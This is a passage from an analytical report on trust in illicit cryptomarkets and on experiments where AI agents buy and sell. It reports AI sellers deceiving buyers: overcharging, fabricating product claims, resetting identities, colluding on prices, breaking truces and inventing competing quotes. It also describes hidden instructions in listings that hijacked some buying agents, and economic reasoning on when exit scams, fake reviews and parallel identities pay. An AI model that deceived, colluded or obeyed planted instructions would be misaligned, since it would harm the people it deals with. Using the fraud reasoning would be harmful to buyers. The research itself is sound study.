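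In each period the seller either works honestly or steals. An honest seller earns a fee on its volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which affects later ratings. A seller that steals takes a large share of the volume at once, pays a fixed cost to reset its identity and starts again from almost nothing. The seller chooses whichever option is worth more, with future income discounted.

Honesty and theft are easiest to compare when reputation changes slowly. Let *f* be the fee, θ the share a thief can take, and *d* the discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar earned one period later. Each unit of volume is worth *f*/(1 − *d*) to a seller who stays honest permanently and θ to one who steals it now. A better reputation brings more volume, which raises both the total value of staying honest and the total a seller could steal. It therefore makes the seller more trustworthy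 if *f*/(1 − *d*) is greater than θ, and more tempted to steal if θ is greater.

The baseline sets *f* at 0.06 and θ at 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 per unit of volume, well above θ, so a better reputation gives a seller more reason to stay honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth only 0.6. Small sellers still stay honest, because the fixed reset cost outweighs the little they could steal, but large ones do not. At the baseline reset cost, a seller with perfect ratings prefers honesty until its record reaches about a fifth of full maturity, and theft after that. Exit scams follow this logic, so a buyer who always picks the seller with the longest record may be picking the one with the most to gain from cheating.

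Gatta and colleagues find that, other things being equal, theft is more attractive when the seller can keep trading under its old name with a lower score than when it has to start afresh. A vendor with 1,000 good ratings who cheats 50 buyers would still have about 95 per cent positive feedback, even if all of them left negative feedback. Identity resets are most dangerous when a seller can build up trade quickly under a new name.

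The model then adds a deposit, proportional to the seller's volume, which the seller forfeits for stealing. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and tying up money costs the seller 3 per cent of the deposit each period. By the same formula, a deposit of about 8 per cent of volume is enough to make honesty the better choice for every seller who wants to stay in business. A seller who plans to quit after this period has no future fees to lose, so the deposit would have to be about two-thirds of volume.

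This protection also burdens honest sellers. The model predicts that they put less effort into quality when deposits are larger, because extra business is worth less to them. Their effort also falls as their ratings improve, because they have less left to gain, and rises with maturity. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can even increase some sellers' temptation to steal, though in the slow-changing case it never makes an honest seller do so.

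Gatta and colleagues chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, not to match any real market. The model leaves out arrest. It assumes that ratings always reflect quality, with no fakes, and that customers respond mechanically to the record. The deposit works only if someone can establish that the seller stole, which market staff can seldom do when the dispute is over a parcel.

### An exit scam worked through

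A simpler calculation shows which of these factors matters most. The example is an illustration with invented numbers. A vendor makes a profit of *p* per period and could steal an amount *E* in an exit scam. Afterwards the vendor pays a reset cost *k* and trades without profit for *T* periods while building a new record. With discount factor *d*, honesty pays if

p(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) + k ≥ E

The left side is the profit the vendor loses by stealing plus the cost of setting up again. Suppose the vendor makes $100 per period, setting up again costs $50, and there is $1,000 to steal.

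| Situation | Periods without profit (T) | Discount factor (d) | Cost of stealing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new record takes long to build | 20 | 0.95 | $1,333 | Honesty |
| A new record is quick to build | 5 | 0.95 | $502 | Theft |
| Slow to build, but the future is less certain | 20 | 0.90 | $928 | Theft |

The fee for a new identity makes up only $50 of the $1,333, and nearly all the rest comes from the time needed to win customers again. With a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is the better choice only if a new identity must go at least 13 periods without profit. These periods are Friedman and Resnick's dues in another form, and anything that shortens them makes theft more attractive. Agents could shorten them with false reviews. They could also run several identities side by side, so that a replacement with a respectable record is ready when they steal. Gatta and colleagues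 mention that one owner might control many agents, but leave it to later work.

A higher discount factor means the vendor expects the business to last. If police close other markets and vendors doubt that their own will survive the year, they value future profits less and have more reason to steal. Enforcement may therefore increase fraud among the vendors who remain. That hurts buyers, but it undermines trust in the market, which police may regard as a success.

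More trade does not by itself do much to change a vendor's incentive to steal, because doubling normal business doubles both the profit and the amount there is to steal. But if many buyers' agents respond to the same discount, the sudden rush of orders may bring the vendor several weeks' worth of early payments in a day, with no matching rise in future profit.

A forfeitable deposit goes on the left side of the formula. In the second row of the table, a deposit of about $500 would be enough to restore honesty. That is half of what the vendor could steal, and a new vendor would have to raise it before making a sale.

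### Escrow moves the temptation to the operator

Escrow changes the other side of the formula by reducing what the vendor can steal. If four-fifths of the $1,000 were in escrow, the vendor could take only $200 and would earn more by staying honest, even if they could return to business quickly after cheating.

The operator now holds the other $800, along with the money from every other vendor's orders. Suppose it takes a 5 per cent commission and has a discount factor of 0.95. Sales of $20,000 per period bring in $1,000, so its future commissions are worth $1,000/(1 − 0.95), or $20,000, the same as one period's sales. If orders spend more than one period in escrow on average, the operator holds more than the value of all the commissions it could earn by staying honest. A market ten times as large would hold and earn ten times as much, so size alone doesn't protect buyers.

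Real operators often behave better than this calculation predicts for long stretches. They may expect the market to grow, fear angry customers or hold escrow money only briefly. Still, the calculation suggests that the danger is greatest when money comes in faster than the operator expects to keep earning it, as when Archetyp's users moved to Abacus in large numbers.

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) notes that users have to trust a market's operator to be competent as well as honest, since hackers have also emptied markets' escrow accounts. It proposes holding the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds under fixed rules.

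### Automatic payment in place of trust

In *The Ring of Gyges*, Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016) had already considered how criminals might use such programs as "criminal smart contracts". They call a contract "commission-fair" if it guarantees that the crime and the payment for it either both happen or neither does. Criminals who had such a contract would not need reputation systems, which Juels and colleagues call fragile, or intermediaries, who may cheat them or be working with the police. In the exit-scam example, *E* would be zero because the vendor would have nothing to run off with, so a vendor with no history would be as safe to deal with as one with 1,000 ratings.

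The theory is most plausible for digital goods, because a program can check some properties of a file before releasing the money. But those properties may not include the ones the buyer cares about. Juels and colleagues point out that stolen credentials may be genuine but worthless because the owner has cancelled them.

Physical goods are much harder because, as Schwartzbach explains, no program can establish whether a parcel arrived, so his contract needs an arbiter. The buyer's payment stays locked while the seller ships the goods. A buyer who says that nothing came must back the complaint with a wager. The seller can give in, or match the wager and let the arbiter decide. The winner gets the payment and their own wager back, and the loser forfeits theirs.

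Schwartzbach proves that the wager gives both sides a definite reason to be honest only if the arbiter is wrong less than half the time. For a price *x* and an error rate *g*, the wager must be between *xg*/(1 − *g*) and *x*(1 − *g*)/*g*. On a $100 order, it can be anywhere between $25 and $400 if the arbiter is wrong 20 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 45 per cent the range shrinks to between $82 and $122, and at 50 per cent it disappears.

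Deciding a dispute over an illicit sale more accurately than a coin toss can be hard, because nearly all the evidence comes from the buyer and the vendor. A photograph of an empty box proves little, and a postal receipt shows that the vendor sent something but not what was inside. An AI evaluator would have the same poor evidence, and image generators make it easier to fabricate more. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses the idea that smart contracts with AI could replace "honor among thieves", but acknowledges that judging such real-world evidence is not straightforward.

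Automatic payment on a blockchain also makes mistakes permanent, whereas a bank can often reverse them. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of an intended $100 tip. Even if a contract settled every dispute perfectly, the vendor would still have cryptocurrency to exchange for ordinary money. Authorities keep some control at the points where people make that exchange, although Marino and Juels consider that control incomplete.

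### Finding partners and faking records

As long as programs cannot verify deliveries, trade in physical goods will depend heavily on vendors' records. Agents make those records easier to search and to fake, and Shahidi and colleagues expect fake-identity attacks to become harder to detect.

How far agents could lower the cost of fake reviews depends on how the market collects ratings. Agents could do nearly all the work of running the accounts and writing believable comments. But where a rating requires a paid order, they cannot avoid the market's commission on each fake sale. At 5 per cent, 50 fake sales of $100 each would cost $250 in commission. That would not deter the vendor in the example, for whom cutting the rebuilding time from 20 periods to 5 lowers the cost of stealing by $831. Where anyone can leave a rating without paying for an order, faking would cost almost nothing.

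If agents reduce the effort of faking a good record faster than the effort of finding partners, buyers have reason to distrust good records, including honest ones. New vendors then have to accept worse terms for longer, and buyers stay with the sellers they know, so better search brings them few new partners. If the effort of finding partners falls faster, more strangers trade, and honest vendors have more future business to protect. The net effect of agents on trust depends on which falls faster, and that can't be determined from theory alone.

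The answer may well differ between markets. Trust could get worse on cryptomarkets, where agents would save buyers little effort but vendors have much to gain from better fake ratings. Private channels and groups may have few ratings worth faking, so easier search could help trade more there, but buyers would still need another way to tell an honest seller from a thief.

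## What experiments with AI buyers and sellers found

Researchers have begun giving AI agents goods, money and a market to measure how well the agents search, bargain and react to a bad record. The goods were lawful, and in all but one experiment they existed only in software.

### A market among colleagues

The exception took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in December 2025. For *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget and spent up to ten minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Each then got an agent with instructions based on that interview. The agents posted items in a Slack channel, made offers and haggled in ordinary language, and nobody could step in once trading began. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and swapped the goods.

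The agents found partners and agreed prices without any fixed procedure. They also made odd mistakes. One bought its principal a duplicate of the snowboard he already owned, and another made up a story about moving house. Still, participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel to compare models. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges.

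In the mixed runs, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

Opus agents may have made their extra deals by reaching the good offers before Haiku agents did, so those deals do not show that better models create more trade. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. The real run, which used only Opus agents, produced 186, slightly fewer than the average of about 199 in the three simulated runs. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates are weaker because agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder.

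People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on the price after adjusting for higher asking prices. If the best models refuse illegal trades, illicit buyers may have to use weaker ones, and they could overpay without realising it.

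The setting lacked most of what makes illicit trade hard. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and a seller who failed to hand over a bicycle would have had to face the buyer at work. Project Deal is good evidence that agents can match buyers with sellers and bargain, but it doesn't show whether they can vet trading partners, because they never had to judge whether a stranger would deliver.

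### Too many sellers to choose from

Agents have a harder time when they must choose from a long list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants ordered from AI-run restaurants and building contractors. Each invented customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order missing any one of these was worth nothing to the customer. The assistants searched for businesses, asked about their prices and extras, and chose an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

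GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool supplied the three best matches. The assistants did worse with ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the extras.

More search results led to worse choices. Raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. This casts doubt on the idea that agents would make searching easier by reading every listing on every site. The problem may not last, because these are 2025 models and ordinary software could shorten the list before the model reads it.

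The assistants also tended to take the first offer that arrived, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. The test may not support this conclusion. The three businesses were identical in a companion test of search order, and if the offers here were equally good too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first.

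Some businesses tried to mislead the assistants with fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about rivals or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. When a business used hidden instructions, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent it all their payments. Cryptomarket vendors write their own listings, so they could try the same tricks on any agent that reads them. But the simulated market had no ratings and no memory of earlier orders, so the experiment could not test whether a record of cheating would have protected the assistants.

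### Sellers who know more than buyers

A drug buyer can seldom measure purity, and a car owner often cannot tell whether a repair was necessary. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used a standard laboratory game to study this information gap. Four sellers and four buyers, all GPT-5.1 agents, trade repairs. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which.

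A cheap fix costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive fix costs 6 and solves big ones too. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers post a price for each fix, and buyers either pick a seller or stay out and receive 1.6. A dishonest seller can undertreat by using the cheap fix on a big problem, overcharge by billing for the expensive fix after using the cheap one, or use the expensive fix when the cheap one would do.

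Erlei and Meub first ran one-shot markets, 50 for each combination of rules and instructions. The instructions gave sellers no goal, or told them to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller. Without rules, sellers with no goal or a selfish one planned to cheat every time, while those told to care about fairness or the joint payoff were mostly honest. Buyers avoided all sellers except those maximising the joint payoff, who attracted almost every buyer with low prices but made losses. A liability rule, which forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem, brought every buyer into the market whatever the sellers' goal. Sellers with no goal or a selfish one still overcharged, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers.

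In the 16-round version, sellers soon cut their prices, and most buyers were trading by the fourth round. Sellers with no goal or a selfish goal kept cheating. In half of these markets, buyers could recognise sellers they had used before, but they never saw other buyers' experiences. Their information was more like a cryptomarket customer's own history with a vendor than a star rating.

The table compares the 16-round results with those of people who had played the same game in an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. Each cell gives the rate when buyers could not recognise sellers, then the rate when they could.

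| Sellers | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% → 85% | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% → 88% | 100% → 87% | 62% → 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 67% → 78% | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 100% → 99% | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 100% → 100% | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% |

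People cheated less on both measures when buyers could recognise them, but GPT-5.1 sellers did not consistently do so. The rise in overcharging from 62 to 100 per cent should be read with caution, because a separate analysis of what sellers intended shows a fall of about two percentage points.

The effect of recognising sellers on buyers' income also depended on the sellers' instructions. When sellers had no stated goal, the four buyers together earned $184 over 16 rounds if they could recognise sellers and $103 if they could not. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, the buyers earned $55 if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

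The AI buyers contributed to the problem by entering the market whenever prices were low enough, even if those prices gave the seller a strong incentive to cheat. Nearly all the trade in a round tended to go to a single seller, whereas people spread their purchases more widely. On cryptomarkets, a buyer's own experience with a vendor is the best protection against fraud. An agent that disregards a bad experience whenever the price falls would lose that protection.

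This was a harsh test of reputation because everyone knew the market would end after round 16. A self-interested seller has no reason to be honest in the last round, so buyers have no reason to trust it then. That removes the seller's reason to be honest in round 15, and so on back to the start. Theory therefore predicts cheating in every round, but people were more honest than that. Cryptomarket vendors seldom know when their market will close, unless they are planning an exit scam.

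### Ratings that cost sellers nothing

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added public ratings. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents, traded for ten rounds. Prices were fixed at $8 for high-quality goods and $3 for low-quality goods, but sellers could label low-quality goods as high-quality. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4, an honest low-quality sale $1 and a mislabelled sale $6. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and gave a thumbs up or down.

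In another version of the market, sellers could also back a claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and received the deposit if the claim was false. Averaged over five runs, 13 per cent of sales (46 of 357) were mislabelled when the market had only ratings, compared with 3 per cent (14 of 462) when deposits were available. Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

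Lei and colleagues conclude that AI sellers exploit the weaknesses of ratings without being told to. Part of their evidence comes from interviews during the simulation, in which every seller said it would sell low quality in a final round and 63 per cent of answers favored an identity reset. But the questions were hypothetical. Sellers had to suppose that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted, or, for the reset question, that fraud had already ruined their record. The sellers' actual use of the reset option, about 11 times per run, is better evidence.

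A more serious problem is that bad ratings did not hurt sellers in this market, because buyers had so much money that every listed item sold. A seller that maximised profit would have mislabelled everything, so a mislabelling rate of 13 per cent is surprisingly low, as is the 26 per cent in the runs with interviews. The models may have been acting on their instructions, which said that a higher rating "may attract more buyers". The experiment is a weak test of ratings, because it shows only that deposits work better than ratings that carry no penalty.

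The result for deposits is more useful. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a seller who mislabels earns 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 from labelling honestly once *p* exceeds a quarter. But the simulation settled every challenge correctly, which nobody can do for a disputed parcel.

### Sellers that did not learn from lost sales

Bad ratings reduced sales in the experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. AI merchants saw only some of the features of products from real catalogues, then wrote listings for them. The main measure was, of the features they added, the share that the product's full record did not support. Under pressure to win sales, that share was 63 to 80 per cent across models, even though the prompt told them to be honest. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of that instruction, and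 none worked reliably on every model.

AI buyers chose a listing padded with invented features over an honest one at least 80 per cent of the time. People who could not check the claims might well do the same, but the experiment did not test this.

In the simulated market, false claims led to complaints, complaints lowered the merchant's rating, and a lower rating reduced its sales. This penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. It worked only when the software added a short note after each fall in the rating, prompting the merchant to reconsider its behaviour. With a lasting reminder of that note, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note sent at the same moments had no effect. Explaining in every round that lies would reduce sales also did little,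 and false claims stayed near 50 per cent.

A vendor whose sales dropped would presumably look for the reason, whether they did the selling themselves or used an AI agent and watched its sales. The failure may therefore come partly from leaving the agent unsupervised, and anyone who wants an honest agent can easily add a note. The four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were also well behind the best available when the paper appeared.

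A rating system can protect buyers even if no seller reforms, because low-rated sellers get less business. The penalty protected buyers without hurting honest merchants, because it counted only complaints above the level expected from mistakes. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty. But a low rating stops protecting buyers if the seller changes its name.

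### One cheat with nine accounts

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested a market in which a dishonest seller could change identities. Twelve seller accounts offered used cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. The number of accounts run by a single deceiver, who advertised poor cars as better ones, was set at zero, three, six or nine. Each account's rating was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the rating of one of the deceiver's accounts fell below 30 per cent, the deceiver replaced it with a new account that started at 80 per cent.

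The deceiver took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue with three fake accounts. With nine, it took 10 to 17 per cent, depending on whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the fake accounts' ratings fell to between 40 and 50 per cent. Karten and colleagues say buyers did not systematically exploit this gap.

That judgement seems too harsh. Nine of the twelve sellers were fake, yet they received at most about a sixth of the revenue, so the buyers must have avoided most of their offers. They did so partly by buying less, with bids falling from about ten per round to six. The mistakes they did make were expensive, and the Gemini buyers lost money overall when there were six fake accounts. It is unclear how much the ratings helped, because a suspicious description or price could also have put buyers off.

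The starting rating of 80 per cent helped the deceiver because a new account looked much better than a fake account with a history. A new cryptomarket vendor, by contrast, starts with no record. A lower starting rating would have made resets less attractive.

### Model, prompt or market rules

These experiments differ in their models, prompts and rules, so comparing one with another cannot show which of these matters. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative.

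The goal in the prompt had the largest effect on fraud. In Erlei and Meub's game, telling sellers to care only about fairness reduced undertreatment from nearly 100 per cent to 5 per cent or less. Yang and colleagues' honesty instructions had a much smaller effect, perhaps because they came alongside an instruction to win sales. Giving an agent a goal of fairness seems to change its behavior more than adding a rule to a goal of profit. This offers illicit buyers little protection, because the vendor writes the prompt and will usually want profit.

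Models given the same task also behaved differently. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and lets them email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 agreed to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

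Honesty did not rise or fall steadily from one Claude model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception by that model, although it joined price cartels. It also earned much less than earlier Claude models and fell for scam suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation had returned, including a lie to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote. An honest agent may still be easy to deceive, so a buyer would need to test both its honesty and its resistance to scams. But these few incidents come from a game about making as much money as possible, and they do not establish how often any model would deceive a customer.

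Market rules can matter more than the choice of model. Karten and colleagues also had five AI-run firms sell the same product for a simulated year. When each customer compared three firms, 87 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash firms and 67 per cent of GPT 5.4 firms went bankrupt after undercutting one another, but no Sonnet 4.6 firm did. When each customer compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt whichever model ran them, even when the prompt told every firm to keep its price above cost. If agents made every vendor's price visible to every buyer, illicit vendors could face similar pressure to undercut one another, though a person losing money can stop trading or override the agent.

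Rules that help people can also fail with agents. In the repair game, one rule let buyers verify which fix they had received, so sellers could no longer overcharge. When buyers could not recognise sellers, the rule raised the share of possible gains that people achieved from 13 to 34 per cent, but for GPT-5.1 agents with no stated goal, the share fell from 47 to 9 per cent. The agent sellers kept providing fixes too minor to solve the problem, and the buyers did not work out from the prices which fix a seller had reason to choose.

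Liability and deposits gave better results because cheating brought an immediate loss or was impossible. Deposits were less reliable when Lei and colleagues posted a message in the sellers' channel about a price war. Mislabelled sales then averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Traders with nothing to fear

None of these experiments involved illegal goods, so they did not test whether a model would refuse to arrange a drug deal. A refusal would end the trade before any skill at searching or bargaining mattered. An illicit market would contain only the models that agree to take part, and those may bargain or cheat differently from the models tested.

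Nobody in the experiments risked arrest either. An illicit buyer must consider that police may be running a well-rated vendor's account and that every message could become evidence. Fear of arrest might keep an agent's principal with a few known vendors, which would restore some of the repeat trade that the GPT-5.1 buyers neglected. It might also stop the principal from using an agent at all.

The cheats in the simulations were models following a goal or a fixed scheme, and they did not threaten anyone. A human thief could spend weeks learning which messages make a particular agent pay, then use them against everyone who runs it. Agents would probably do worse against such a person than they did in these experiments. Only Project Deal put real possessions at stake, and the worst likely outcome there was a poor price or an unwanted purchase, such as a snowboard.

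### Which reputation lessons carry over

On cryptomarkets, vendors have a reason to protect their records because buyers rely on them. This applies only partly to AI agents. The AI car buyers mostly avoided accounts with bad records, as human buyers try to do, but the AI merchants did not become more honest when lying lowered their ratings and sales, unless extra software drew attention to the loss. An illicit vendor could correct for this by checking the results and changing the prompt, though one who left hundreds of agents unattended might not.

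AI buyers will stick with reliable sellers, as cryptomarket buyers do, only if someone designs the system to make them. GPT-5.1 buyers could recognise sellers that had cheated them but still went back for a low price. A program that kept its own record of deliveries and blocked bad sellers would fix this without a better model.

Forfeitable deposits seem to carry over best to AI agents, because they do not depend on an agent acting to protect its future record. They would still work better for files than for parcels, because someone has to establish that the seller cheated, which is easier with files.

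A fairer test of ratings would use current models, hide when the market ends, and let poorly rated sellers lose customers. It would also let human principals see the results and change their agents' instructions between rounds. If AI sellers still cheated as often, ratings would support illicit trade between agents much less well than they have between people.

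## Reported cases of software agents in illicit markets

Laboratory markets leave out police, determined thieves and models that refuse to take part, so a few real cases would be more useful than many simulations. There are few, and most of the reported ones involve play money, unverified advertisements or accounts that a person may have been running. The best-documented case is more than ten years old, and the software in it exercised no judgement.

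### A program that bought ecstasy at random

In 2014 Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who make art as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, set up a program called the Random Darknet Shopper. For three months it had $100 in Bitcoin to spend each week on randomly chosen goods from a cryptomarket, according to Sophos (2015). Its purchases included ten ecstasy tablets and a bogus scan of a Hungarian passport, and the artists exhibited them in St. Gallen, Switzerland.

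The day after the exhibition closed in January 2015, the public prosecutor seized the bot and its purchases. Next Nature (2015) reported that the stated reason was to keep the pills from reaching anyone else. Three months later the authorities returned everything except the pills, which had tested positive for MDMA and were destroyed. Dazed reported that nobody faced charges. The artists had earlier told the magazine that the prosecutors were enjoying being part of the project.

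This case leaves no doubt that a program ordered an illegal drug and that the drug arrived, because the authorities held the goods and tested the tablets. The laboratory test also showed what the tablets contained, which can rarely be learned from cryptomarket reviews. But the program only automated the purchase. It did not do a broker's main work, such as comparing vendors, reading ratings and haggling.

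The legal outcome is a poor guide to what would happen to someone using a brokering agent. Next Nature asked whether the software or its makers should answer for such a purchase, and whether the answer would change as AI became more capable, but the Swiss decision did not have to settle either question. The artists displayed their drugs in public and their program picked them at random, whereas someone who tells an agent to find a particular drug at a good price has personally chosen what to buy, even if the agent does everything else.

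### Molt Road, from "Silk Road but for agents" to a game

Molt Road, a marketplace intended only for AI agents, appeared at the end of January 2026. The fullest account is *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (Cardiet, 2026), on the blog of the security company Vectra AI. The site was first called Open Road, and its creator described it as "Silk Road but for agents". Agents could register through a programming interface, post listings, complete bounties and build a reputation, while people were meant only to watch.

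Early versions of the site had categories for substances, contraband, weapons and documents. Many listings offered things an AI agent might be imagined to want, such as leaked training data, forged credentials, "memory wipe" services and prompts for bypassing a model's safety training. There were bounties for unrestricted model weights, and daily quests encouraged agents to post listings and complete sales. In early February the site showed dozens of agents and some recorded trades.

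The site described its credits as fake and its listings as roleplay. A recorded trade therefore shows that two accounts went through the steps of a sale, but not whether either had anything illegal to sell. Within days, the categories were changed to services, consulting, development, content and "other", and the listings and bounties were gone.

The creator also discussed moving to real payments. Molt Road seems to have begun handling withdrawable tokens soon afterwards, because on 8 February a poster on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, alleged a fault in its treasury. According to the poster, the site recorded deposits correctly but could mark a withdrawal as failed even though the tokens had left. The poster claimed to have contacted the team, received no reply and moved the remaining funds to prevent further losses. Molt Road had not confirmed any of this when Cardiet wrote, and the sums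 appear to have been small.

If the post is accurate, the escrow system failed within about two weeks because of a bookkeeping error, and a stranger ended up holding the money. Cryptomarket users have long run the same risk with careless operators, and replacing an operator's staff with software does not remove it.

On 9 February the creator relaunched Molt Road as a game without tokens, wallets or real payments. The game released items of varying rarity every 15 minutes, and agents collected them, traded them for closed credits and rose through criminal ranks.

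Some security companies had made much more alarming claims. Hudson Rock's *The Autonomous Adversary*, published on 1 February 2026, called Molt Road "effectively a black market for autonomous agents". It said that agents there were trading stolen access to corporate networks, malicious add-ons and zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws still unknown to the maker. The agents supposedly bought the exploits with ransomware proceeds.

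The evidence offered for this trade is a screenshot of listings. Hudson Rock identifies no purchase on the site, and its account of an agent that steals credentials, extorts a company and reinvests the ransom is a hypothetical that begins with "Imagine". The site calls its own listings roleplay, so a listing for stolen credentials is very weak evidence that anyone had them to sell.

Cardiet describes what happened more carefully, but she also writes that agents rather than people "negotiate, execute, and fulfill tasks", and her account doesn't establish that agents did this without people directing them. Her argument about speed is stronger. One developer built Molt Road in under a week, which suggests that the software for an illicit market has become quick to build. But a market also needs vendors with goods and buyers willing to pay, and there is no sign that Molt Road had either.

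Both companies have a commercial interest in the threat. Five web searches and two searches of research papers found no independent account of Molt Road, so most of the story depends on Cardiet's post, which its screenshots partly support.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Researchers have examined Moltbook far more closely than Molt Road. It opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, many of them running on the open-source framework OpenClaw. The site's dashboard showed a figure of nearly 900,000, which Hudson Rock treated as the number of active agents.

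Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* soon gave reason to doubt such figures. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found an exposed key that opened the site's entire database. The 1.5 million registered agents had only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. A person could post as an "agent", and the site had no way to check. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers also confirmed they could alter live posts. 404 Media reported that the exposed database would let anyone take control of agents on the site. According to Tran (2026) in *Lessons from Moltbook*, an account could be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a person's script or a person.

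Owners do not necessarily write their agents' posts, so the 88-to-1 ratio does not measure how much of the activity people directed. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent should post at fairly regular intervals unless a person prompts it. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

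These percentages depend heavily on how often an agent posts when it wakes. If an agent posts with probability *p* at each waking, independently of what it did before, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posted one time in ten would score 0.95 with no person involved, and changing its settings could push the score past 1. Li's method could therefore misclassify many agents that rarely post as human-directed.

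Li's main check on the method is also hard to interpret, because the paper explains the results in two contradictory ways. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login. In the first six hours after it returned, 87.7 per cent of the accounts posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li attributes this to scheduled agents having to wait for their owners to notice the outage and log them in again. But over the first few days after the restart, the share of regular posters was unusually high, at 47.9 per cent. The paper attributes this to scheduled agents that needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before the human operators. Two other signals, the content of posts and owners' profiles, had no significant association with timing.

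Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a given Moltbook agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. On this safer view, Moltbook posts can't count as independent behaviour by agents without further evidence, even if Li's figure of 54.8 per cent is too high.

Ayan collected 2.19 million posts from the forum over 61 days and found that 62.8 per cent were transactional. Nearly all of these were short messages in a fixed format that claimed newly issued cryptocurrency tokens. Outside developers had introduced the scheme, and owners configured their agents to join in. Claiming a token this way does not require an agent to choose a partner, bargain or trust a seller.

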